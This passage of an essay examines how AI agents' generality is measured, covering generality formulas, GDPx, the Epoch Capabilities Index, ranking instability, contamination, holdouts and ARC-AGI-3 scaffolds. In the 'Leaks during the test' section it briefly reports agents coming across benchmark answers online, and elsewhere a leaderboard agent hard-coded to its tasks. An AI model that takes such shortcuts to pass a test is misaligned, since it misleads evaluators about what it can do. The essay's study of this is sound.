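Changing the definition of difficulty has a similar effect on real data. The designers applied the measure to 419 classifiers, programs that sorted 150 iris flowers into three species. They rated each flower's difficulty first by whether its most similar neighbours belonged to other species, and then by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify it. The most general classifier was a decision-tree hybrid under the first definition and a support vector machine under the second. The most capable classifier also changed.

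For agents, a difficulty scale has to cover tasks as different as cancelling a booking and repairing a program. If the scale rates every repair task as harder than every booking task, an agent that completes every booking task but no repair tasks will have zero spread and count as perfectly general, even though it works in only one of the two settings.

### A restatement that changes the measure

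Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to ask how general models are instead of whether they are intelligent. They argue that researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and that scores on tests meant to measure it are poor guides to which models people prefer or how well models do practical work. Measuring generality requires only a record of how models perform on a wide range of tasks.

They give two accounts of generality. The first is simply a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which is a weighted average. They then object, correctly, that an average is insufficient, because one system may fail only trivial tasks while another with the same average fails only hard ones. To distinguish such systems, they adopt the idea of spread, but with a different formula:

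S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks a model solves. The formula is a variance multiplied by the model's capability, and generality is again 1/S. The formula measures whether the model's successes are close together on the difficulty scale, which they can be at any level of difficulty. Dhar and colleagues, however, say that a small S means success concentrated on easier tasks, followed by a clean decline.

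For the agent that solves only the easier half, h̄ is 2.5 and S² is about 10.4. For the agent that solves only the harder half, h̄ is 7.5, but the distances from that average are the same, so S² is again about 10.4. The restated measure therefore gives both agents a generality of 0.31, even though the first solves every easy task and the second solves none of them.

| Agent | S² in the restatement | Generality in the restatement | Spread in the 2021 measure |
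|---|---|---|---|
| Solves only the easier half | 10.4 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Solves only the harder half | 10.4 | 0.31 | 7.07 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 41.7 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Solves everything | 83.3 | 0.11 | 0 |

Even more strangely, the agent in the last row, which solves every task, gets the lowest generality of the four because its successes are spread across the whole range of difficulty. An agent that solves only tasks between difficulties 9 and 10 would get about 3.5, more than ten times the score of any agent in the table. The 2021 formula avoids this problem because it compares an agent's successes with the easiest tasks it could have solved, not with the centre of its own successes.

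The mistake doesn't undermine the argument for looking at the whole curve, but evaluators shouldn't use the restated formula to rank agents. The claim that spread is stable when the mix of tasks shifts also depends on a difficulty scale that everyone accepts.

### Which tasks count, and for how much

Most published comparisons of agents collect tasks from several fields and report one overall score, without trying to measure difficulty. A recent example is *GDPx*, a benchmark from the technology research firm SemiAnalysis. It has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, biology, law, finance and software engineering. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%.

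Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the domains in *GDPx* because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models are worth their cost. They therefore reject weighting by each industry's share of the economy, and deliberately omit government, property and insurance. This is a reasonable way to track the commercial value of leading models, but it gives the omitted fields a weight of zero, so an agent could become much better at insurance work without raising its score.

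The overall scores don't show the large differences between domains. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design. Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and software engineering, while GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and in tasks related to AI improving itself. Muse Wonder Full, which was fourth overall, was best at cybersecurity.

A stricter average would not help here. Nearly every model scored exactly 0 in finance and law, so its worst score and geometric mean would also be 0. These measures can separate systems only if the tasks are easy enough for at least one system to complete some of them in every domain. Scores in finance and law currently give little evidence about which model is more general, but they do show that none of the models is general over the full set at this level of difficulty.

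Some low scores also reflect safety filters rather than inability. Several models have classifiers that block requests flagged as dangerous, and these sometimes interrupted the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those three domains. The full ranking is more useful to a laboratory choosing an agent for biology, which needs to know that the agent will refuse some of the work, while the second is more useful to someone estimating what the underlying model can do without the filters. Kan and colleagues say that the second ranking matches their own impressions of the models, but that is only modest evidence that the remaining domains are the right ones.

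### One scale for many benchmarks

An ordinary average also requires every system to take the same tests. Otherwise a model can look better because its developer reported results on easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by estimating model capability and benchmark difficulty at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index used 41 benchmarks in mid-2026.

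The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score changes as capability rises above or falls below that level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points. Two models of similar strength are therefore easier to tell apart on ARC-AGI, provided they are close to its level.

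The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmark scores then determine all the other values. Legg and Hutter had to decide in advance how much each environment should count, whereas the index infers each benchmark's difficulty and slope from models' results, although people still choose the benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first fitted this kind of model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover less than a fifth of the possible pairings, so a method that can handle missing scores is useful. They acknowledge that no single number can fully describe an AI model, but test how well one can do so. The fitted numbers explained an average of 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

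A single number can summarize scores on many tasks well because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. Benchmarks in different categories agreed almost as well (median 0.68) as those in the same category (0.79).

A model's overall capability does not fully predict its score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models scored below their predictions and Gemini models scored above theirs. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the second pattern "Claudiness", which means being strong at coding but weaker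 at vision and mathematics, relative to a model's general level.

The index is therefore a good summary of capability, but it doesn't measure how evenly a model performs across tasks. If two benchmarks have the same difficulty, slope and noise, a model that scores 50% on both will get the same index value as a model that scores 70% on one and 30% on the other. The strong correlations don't measure a single model's evenness either, because they describe a whole population of models. One specialist could be very uneven without changing them much. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own fields.

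Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* can show some of this unevenness by calculating the index from benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. All versions use the same scale, so a model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its general level would suggest. The gaps between a model's domain scores could roughly measure its unevenness.

However, this evenness would be relative to other AI models. Epoch AI notes that the index bases difficulty on how well models perform, not on what people find hard. If all models are bad at something people do easily, the index counts it as a difficult skill, and a model that shares this weakness will look perfectly balanced.

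The scale's units are another problem. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions, just as the gap between IQs of 85 and 100 need not represent the same amount of ability as the gap between 115 and 130. This objection affects rankings on the index less than claims about the size of a gap. Measures such as spread are also more affected than rankings, because they add and subtract difficulties.

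The choice of benchmarks implicitly weights the overall measure. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively count it twice, without adding any information about the models. They would prefer to use answers to individual questions, but many benchmarks only have total scores available. The outside scores they collected also generally came from different scaffolds, so a difference between two models' scores may be partly due to the scaffolds.

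### Varied tests and unstable rankings

Testers could try to avoid the problem of units by ignoring the scores and using only the order of the models on each task. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show the drawbacks of this approach by treating a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Kenneth Arrow showed in the early 1950s that no method of combining rankings has every property one would want.

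According to Zhang and Hardt's version of Arrow's theorem, no benchmark that uses only rankings can meet four conditions at once when it compares at least three models. The benchmark should accept any combination of task rankings, and no single task should dictate the overall ranking. If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking should too. The order of two models should not depend on which other models are in the comparison.

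The last condition is the one that usually fails. In Zhang and Hardt's nine-task example, a model earns a win each time it ranks above another model on a task.

| Number of tasks | Order of three models, best first | Order after model Z joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | W, X, Y | W, X, Z, Y |
| 3 | X, Y, W | X, Z, Y, W |
| 2 | Y, W, X | Y, W, X, Z |

At first W and X tie with 10 wins each, and Y has 7. Z then joins, and the order of the other three stays the same on every task. But X beats Z on all nine tasks, while W beats Z on only six, so X now leads W by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for W, which doesn't affect the order.) A developer could break a tie between two strong models by submitting a weaker one.

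Average scores don't have this flaw, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages, but they do have the problem of weights. To see how serious this problem is, Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks.

They call the first property diversity, meaning how much the ranking of models varies from task to task. It is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order. If two tasks rank three models in opposite orders, it is 1, because each model's ranks add up to the same total.

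The second property is sensitivity. If a tester replaces some of a task's correct answers with random ones, the models' scores on that task move closer together, but their expected order doesn't change. This affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight in the average. Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of such changes that would alter the final ranking most, and recorded the share of all pairs of models that swapped places.

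More diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and sensitivity. The correlation was 0.77 when Zhang and Hardt instead measured sensitivity by the largest change in any one model's rank. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed common-sense questions, science and mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and reweighting could reverse the order of 54% of its pairs of models. GLUE, a collection of fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and reweighting could reverse 11% of its pairs. Eleven benchmarks that used rankings showed the same tendency less strongly, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.50 for the two measures of sensitivity.

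These are worst cases, in which the weights are deliberately chosen to be as disruptive as possible and can reduce some tasks almost to nothing. Ordinary disagreements about weights would change the ranking less. But even when no task could lose more than half its weight, 13% of the pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard could swap order, and one model could move by 45% of the length of the ranking. The sample of benchmarks is small, so the exact correlations matter less than the reason for them, which is that weights affect the overall ranking much more when tasks rank the models differently.

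A test of generality needs tasks that rank agents differently, because specialists can't be identified if every task ranks agents the same way. Zhang and Hardt therefore give testers a reason to publish the score for each task and check how much the overall ranking changes under other plausible weights.

Some models rank in the same order however the benchmarks are weighted. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 17 benchmarks for which Fourati collected results, so no weighted average could put the older model ahead. It beat GPT-5.1 on 16 and trailed by a tenth of a percentage point on the other, so almost any weighting would put it ahead of GPT-5.1 too. The ranking of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends more on the weights. GPT-5.1 led on 13 benchmarks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four, including the tests of software repair and customer service, so a company that mainly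 wanted those two jobs done would have reason to reverse the overall ranking.

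## What makes a test setting unfamiliar to an agent?

A score is evidence of generality only if the setting was unfamiliar to the agent, and an agent can be familiar with a setting through its model or its scaffold. The model's training data may have included the tasks or very similar ones. The scaffold's developers may have studied the setting and written what they learned into the prompts, tools or code.

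Whether a model was trained on a test's tasks is separate from whether its scaffold's developers have seen them. τ-bench's airline tasks have been public since 2024, so a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on them even if its scaffold's developers have never heard of τ-bench. A model whose training ended before τ-bench appeared could also run in a scaffold written by someone who had read every task.

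### Checking the model and the scaffold

The simplest way to check that a setting is new to a model is to compare its release date with the model's knowledge cutoff, since the model can't have trained on something that didn't exist yet. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's cutoff. The game is a sequel, though, so knowledge of the original may have helped.

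A tester can also write new tasks and keep them private. If a model does much better on public tasks than on private ones of equal difficulty, it has probably trained on the public ones.

A model's reasoning occasionally contains direct evidence that a test is familiar. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles reach the model as grids of digits. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the benchmark's own colours for those digits, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark's name. The model had almost certainly learned the format in training, but this doesn't show that it had seen the private puzzles.

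A scaffold is easier to check in one respect, because people can read it. But an instruction such as "keep a list of what each button does" looks general even if its author wrote it after watching an agent fail the test. Testers therefore need to know which settings the developers had seen, or run the scaffold on ones they can't have seen.

The foundation tried this while developing ARC-AGI-3, its collection of puzzle games. It hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three public games, then ran the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The results were uneven. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the scaffold.

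The foundation concludes that a scaffold's success on games its designers have seen does not carry over to new ones. Its example is weak evidence for this. The Duke scaffold helped greatly in TR87 and not at all in BP35, but both games were unfamiliar, since neither was among the three the researchers worked with. BP35 may also be harder. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, only 2 of 14 people finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87.

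### A wider claim needs a wider holdout

A holdout is test material that developers and models do not see until the test. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) propose that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the holdout should differ from the material its developers can see. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks by the breadth of ability each seemed to measure and counted how many had a suitable holdout.

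| Ability the benchmark should measure | What to hold out | Example | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of task | More samples of the same kind | New school mathematics problems | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Samples unlike the public ones | Booking a flight after the website changes its layout | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | Using kinds of website that are absent from the public tasks | 1 of 8 |
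| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | Robotics, for an agent developed on web tasks | 0 of 2 |

If no test tasks are held out from the developers, an agent could score 100% by looking up stored answers. New tasks of the same kind rule this out, but an agent could still pass them by relying on the current layout of one website. Changing the layout would detect that reliance, but an agent that can book flights and do nothing else on the web could still pass. Even an agent that can do anything on the web may be useless outside it, so a claim of full generality needs tests in domains that the developers did not prepare for.

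The counts are generous because Kapoor and colleagues gave credit to designers who had only announced plans for a suitable holdout. Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no holdout and no plans for one. The classification also involved guesswork, since many designers hadn't said how general an ability they meant to measure.

By May 2025 the survey had grown to 33 benchmarks. Eight of them (24%) had a suitable holdout, compared with 29% in the smaller sample. None of the three general-purpose benchmarks held out a domain, and 17 of the 33 had no holdout and no plans for one. One of the better examples was Mind2Web, a test of web agents that holds out two entire categories of website.

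Keeping samples private may no longer be enough even for a narrow claim. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked. Millions of repetitions cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the private ones contain little that is new to the trained model, even though nobody has leaked them. The foundation believes that something like this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. It now recommends that private tasks differ in kind from the public ones.

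### STeP and the hard-coded website

WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit, Wikipedia and an online shop. In 2024 an agent called STeP led its leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, more than double the best result from WebArena's developers and over 10 percentage points ahead of the next agent.

Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written procedures for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, several tasks on the Reddit copy involve visiting a user's profile. STeP adds "/user/" and the person's name to the site's base address, so the model never has to find the profile by exploring the site.

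A procedure that relies on a site's address format stops working if the site changes that format. Even a small risk of failure matters, because an agent may need dozens of such procedures in one task. If each works 99% of the time, a task that needs 30 of them will succeed only about 74% of the time. Testing on WebArena can't reveal this weakness, because its copied sites never change and it doesn't reserve other sites for testing.

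Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to do drastically worse on unseen websites, where none of its procedures would apply. They did not measure this, but it follows fairly directly from how the procedures work. They also found that STeP's developers had left out eight tasks and counted some failures as successes, so the 35.8% figure is unreliable.

STeP can still be a good design for its purpose, since its developers wanted reusable procedures for tasks they knew in advance. But a company would be wrong to treat the leaderboard as a forecast of performance on its own website.

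### Leaks during the test

An agent that nobody has prepared for a test may still find the answers while taking it. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used a language model to search the logs of its runs for shortcuts. This search found eight cases on AssistantBench, which sets time-consuming research tasks on the live web, in which an agent came across the correct answer online. The answers were in research papers or in copies of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

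Not all eight agents cheated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an answer in the dataset but carried on without it, and GPT-4.1 found one in the summary of a paper but decided to solve the task itself. There may also have been more than eight cases, because the team's manual check looked for false alarms among the runs the language model had flagged, not for leaks it had missed.

The same search found the test tasks in one τ-bench scaffold's demonstrations, which came from the benchmark's official repository. By then the team had spent about $1,000 on the runs. High scores alone would not have revealed the problem, because a better agent would also have scored highly. Comparing the demonstrations with the test set beforehand would have revealed it at almost no cost.

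Private answers prevent both kinds of leak. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard lacks this protection for AssistantBench and GAIA (a set of general research questions) because it uses their public tasks, but its team plans to arrange access to the private ones.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the most thorough attempt so far to make every task new. It has 135 games, of which 25 are public demonstrations. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning that ARC Prize sends them to AI companies' servers to test the companies' models. The companies agree not to keep the data. The last 55 are for a competition, and only a few trusted partners have access to them.

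Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning and then plan a solution. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Every game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

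The designers avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, so players need only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry. They also try to avoid games that resemble existing ones or each other. They consider two games probably too similar if one program could play both while being no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. The semi-private and competition games use many mechanics that do not appear in the public ones.

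About ten members of the public tried each game once, without training, and the designers kept only games that at least two people finished. Each game can therefore be solved by some people, but most individuals can't solve all of them. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for the level is:

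min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here h is the median for the people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking and using tools do not count as actions, so the score measures how much experience of the game an agent needs, not how much computation. (The technical report prints a formula that would allow 1.32 for a level, but ARC Prize's documentation gives 1.15 as the maximum.)

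Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. Suppose an agent matches the human median on the first four levels, takes twice the median number of actions on the fifth and fails the sixth. It earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + (5 × 0.25) = 11.25 points out of 21, or 54%. Even with perfect play on the first five levels, it could earn at most 15 out of 21, or 71%. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

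### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's announcement of the model gives the 99.9% figure.

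The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models. It keeps any notes the model writes to itself in its replies available on later turns, but not the model's private reasoning. The other scaffold, the "Provider Adapter", preserves the private reasoning between turns. It also replaces the older part of the record with a summary when the record grows too long (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
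|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The small differences within the right-hand column mean little, because ARC Prize reports single runs, not averages. The Provider Adapter also cost less, with $18,817 spent on the 99.9% run and $26,098 on the 62.7% run.

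Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, all from November 2026. The list does not include the scaffold used for each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the run with the Provider Adapter, so the newer scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Smaller models still score poorly. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

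### Tailoring or fair elicitation?

One interpretation is that the 99.9% comes from tailoring the setup to the benchmark, a view The Next Web takes in its headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI chose these features after studying GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at ARC-AGI-3, so knowledge of the benchmark did influence the choice. When OpenAI first published results with its own settings in July, ARC Prize defended the common scaffold, saying that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

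On the other reading, the standard scaffold prevents the model from working normally. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a task, and its ChatGPT and Codex products use retained reasoning and compaction. In the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn, and the oldest moves gradually dropped out of its record. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

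The second reading is more convincing if tailoring means preparing an agent for a particular setting. Neither feature contains anything about puzzle games, and both would be just as useful for repairing code or changing a flight. They adapt the scaffold to the model rather than to the test. ARC Prize has published a clear example of tailoring, a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves and would be useless in any other game.

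The 62.7% score still shows how Astra performs under the same conditions as its rivals, with only its own notes to rely on. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. But the same conditions don't suit every model equally, because a model that has learned to rely on private reasoning loses more when the scaffold discards that reasoning. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores with labels. It would be a serious mistake to compare one model's Provider Adapter score with another's standard scaffold score.

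The gap between the two scaffolds' scores doesn't show whether the games were unfamiliar to the model, because the same model produced both scores. By September 2026, AI developers had had months to study the 25 public games and could have trained models on millions of imitations. ARC Prize counts such training as overfitting to the benchmark, even if nobody has seen the private games. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It may have done so because it learns fast, but practice on similar games would also have reduced the exploration it needed.

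ARC Prize looks for signs of exposure by comparing scores on public and semi-private games. The comparison is hard to interpret because ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. The technical report describes the public games as easier, while the current testing policy describes them as harder and says to expect lower scores on them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the standard scaffold, which fits the technical report. The comparison also stops being useful once a model scores nearly 100% on both sets.

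Under Kapoor and colleagues' rule, ARC-AGI-3 supports a claim about one domain. It holds out whole games, but they all share the same grid, controls and scoring, and have predictable mechanics and fixed goals. Astra's result is strong evidence that an agent can learn new games of this kind without instructions, but much weaker evidence of how an agent would perform at an unfamiliar airline or law firm. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

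### Can public benchmarks still test generality?

A common way to test general agents is to combine existing public benchmarks, as the Open Agent Leaderboard does with six. These settings may no longer be unfamiliar, because public tasks, and often their solutions, are available online, and some developers have trained agents specifically for τ-bench. An agent's high average might therefore show only that its model was trained on the tests.

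Even if the model saw the test tasks in training, a defender of the test can reply that nobody tuned the scaffold to them. This matters because Kapoor and colleagues consider knowledge of the test in a scaffold a much more serious problem than contaminated training data. A developer can program the answers directly into a scaffold, whereas training only exposes the model to them. If two agents use the same model, both benefit from whatever it memorized, so comparing their scores still provides some information about their scaffolds.

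However, the reply can show only that a scaffold works in six settings without customisation, not that the agent would cope with a setting absent from its model's training data. Contamination can also distort the comparison between scaffolds. If the model has memorised solutions to most of the tasks, a poor scaffold will look almost as good as an excellent one, and a scaffold with a web browser may find answers that a scaffold without one cannot.

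It is also hard to show that nobody tuned the scaffold to the test. Developers of general agents know the famous benchmarks and may keep whichever changes raise scores on them. This can fit the scaffold to those benchmarks even if no single change mentions their subject matter, such as airlines or code repositories.

Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether the field needs general-purpose benchmarks or would do better to combine single-domain ones. A combined suite could meet their strictest condition if its maintainers kept one domain secret. Developers could refine their agents on the public settings, and the maintainers would then run each agent, unchanged, in a domain that neither the developers nor the model had seen.

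## How can one agent be tested in settings with incompatible interfaces?

Most benchmarks accept only agents built in a particular way. τ-bench sends the agent a customer's message or the result of a tool call, and the agent must send a message back. WebArena shows the agent its browsing session so far and requires a browser action, such as clicking, scrolling or typing. Terminal-Bench gives the agent a computer, which it must operate with text commands. An agent built only for τ-bench's interface therefore can't be tested on WebArena, or vice versa.

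An engineer can connect an agent to a benchmark with an incompatible interface by writing an adapter, software that translates between the two. But connecting five agents to six benchmarks this way would take 30 adapters. If they all connect to a shared format, 11 are enough, one for each agent and one for each benchmark. In *CUBE*, Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026) call the extra work an "integration tax" and argue that it limits which laboratories have the resources to test agents widely.

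Benchmarks also differ in what they provide. WebArena's tasks all need the same set of websites, while GAIA provides no tools, so each researcher has to build a search tool and a document reader. Two agents' scores on GAIA may therefore differ because one team wrote a better document reader.

### Five levels of agent evaluation

The 2026 essay in ICLR Blogposts sorts existing tests into five levels, according to what they allow testers to compare.

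| Level | What testers can compare | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agentic skills | Models answering prompts, without acting on a setting | GSM8K (school mathematics), BFCL (tool calls) |
| 2. Domain agents | Models or agents in one interactive setting | τ-bench, AppWorld, WebArena, Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench |
| 3. Cross-model tests | Models on many benchmarks, with a separate agent setup for each | Holistic Agent Leaderboard |
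| 4. Shared protocol | Different agents on many benchmarks, through one compulsory interface | BrowserGym, Harbor |
| 5. General agents | Any agent on any benchmark, through the agent's own interface | None when the essay appeared |

The boundary between the third and fourth levels is less clear than it appears in the table. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also has a general scaffold, which its team has run on several benchmarks, so it can compare more than models.

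BrowserGym, at the fourth level, puts many web benchmarks behind one set of browser actions, which works well for comparing web agents. But if a shop wants to compare an agent that clicks through its website with one that reads its database through function calls, BrowserGym can test only the first. A developer would have to rebuild the second as an agent that clicks through the website, and the score would then measure the rebuilt version.

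Harbor grew out of Terminal-Bench and uses the command line. According to the ICLR essay, this prevents testers from running agents such as Claude Code as their developers intended, because Anthropic built Claude Code around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Lacoste and colleagues, however, write that Harbor runs complete coding agents, including Claude Code, and that each task can come with its own MCP connections.

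Harbor's more serious limitation is the range of settings it can support. It runs each task in its own container, an isolated software environment, and doesn't manage services that several tasks share. In March 2026 its catalogue had at least 46 benchmarks, but it didn't include WebArena or OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use. Harbor has still attracted new users, such as Android Bench, which moved to it in July according to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026).

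### A shared description of task, context and actions

Elron Bandel and colleagues, who wrote the ICLR essay, also built a candidate for the missing fifth level, a test harness called Exgentic that runs the Open Agent Leaderboard. Exgentic describes every benchmark in three parts: the task (what the agent should do), the context (what it should know) and the actions (what it may do). Adapters then present these parts to each agent in the form it normally uses.

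The flight change and the code repair discussed earlier could be translated like this:

| | Changing a flight | Repairing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Help the customer who has contacted the airline | Fix the fault described in this report |
| Context | The airline's policy | Where the code is, and how to submit a repair |
| Actions | Call one of the airline's functions, or send the customer a message | Run a command, or submit the repair |

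For the flight change, the test harness starts with a fresh copy of the airline's database and a simulated customer. It gives the agent the three parts and passes on the customer's opening message. To get her user ID, the agent uses the action "send a message" and receives her reply as the result. An agent without a chat interface can do this too, because it messages the customer by calling a function.

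Next, the agent looks up her profile, which each scaffold does differently. A simple tool-calling scaffold produces a structured request containing the function's name and the ID. Smolagents, a scaffold from the AI company Hugging Face, has the model write a line of Python that calls the function. Claude Code calls it through MCP. The adapters turn all three into the same action, the airline's software carries it out, and the profile goes back to each scaffold in its usual format. Exgentic logs each action with its result. When the conversation ends, τ-bench applies its own scoring rule, as it would without the translation.

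The translator has more work to do for the code repair, because SWE-bench has no standard instructions. EvalScope, another test harness, fills this gap by telling the model to explore the repository with shell commands, edit the files, and finish by printing a fixed line of text followed by its patch, a list of the lines it changed. In the shared description, submitting the patch could be an ordinary action. An agent would then search for the faulty function, edit it, run tests and submit the patch, and SWE-bench's hidden tests would check whether the repair worked.

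The translator also has to remove instructions that apply to only one agent design. For example, τ-bench's reference prompt includes a requirement for valid JSON, which makes no sense for an agent that writes Python. It has to keep the airline's policy, because every agent needs it.

### Why MCP was not enough

A simpler solution would be to publish every benchmark through MCP, which many agents already support. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the case for this. An agent connected to several MCP servers can use all their tools, so its possible actions are the union of the servers' tool lists:

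A = ⋃ Tools(s), taken over all connected servers s.

Each server describes its tools in a standard format, so an agent that has learned to read these descriptions should be able to use tools it has never seen. The guide outlines SWE-bench as an MCP server with five tools that read files, write files, search the code, run tests and apply a patch.

MCP can carry an agent's actions in this way, but it doesn't run an evaluation, so the guide has to add a reward equal to the fraction of tests that pass after the repair. This reward changes the benchmark, because a repair that passes nine out of ten tests would earn 0.9, whereas SWE-bench would count it as a failure.

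Besides tools for the agent to act through, a test needs a way to set up each task and check the result. In *MCPMark* (2025), a benchmark in which agents work entirely through MCP tools, the test harness puts each application into a known starting state, lets the agent work, runs a script to check the final state and then restores the original state. CUBE, a standard proposed by Lacoste and colleagues, keeps MCP for the agent's actions and adds separate commands to reset a task, evaluate the result and clean up afterwards.

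Agents also support different parts of MCP. The protocol offers tools, resources (documents or data the agent can read) and prompts (reusable instructions). The ICLR essay lists five common agent frameworks. All five supported tools, but only Claude Code supported resources and only OpenAI's Agents SDK supported prompts. If τ-bench supplied the airline's policy as a resource, the other four frameworks would have no standard way to read it. A benchmark designer could put the policy in the task description instead, but a shared evaluation format is meant to settle such decisions.

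Bandel and colleagues also object to making any single protocol compulsory, because researchers may want to test the protocol itself. The developers of AXI, a set of command-line tools for agents, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 14 browser tasks through seven interfaces, five times each. Success was 99% or 100% with every interface. The average cost per task ranged from 7.4 cents with AXI's own tool to 12 cents with one of the four MCP versions. The developers were testing their own product, and the tasks were too easy to reveal differences in success, but the comparison would have been impossible in a test that required MCP.

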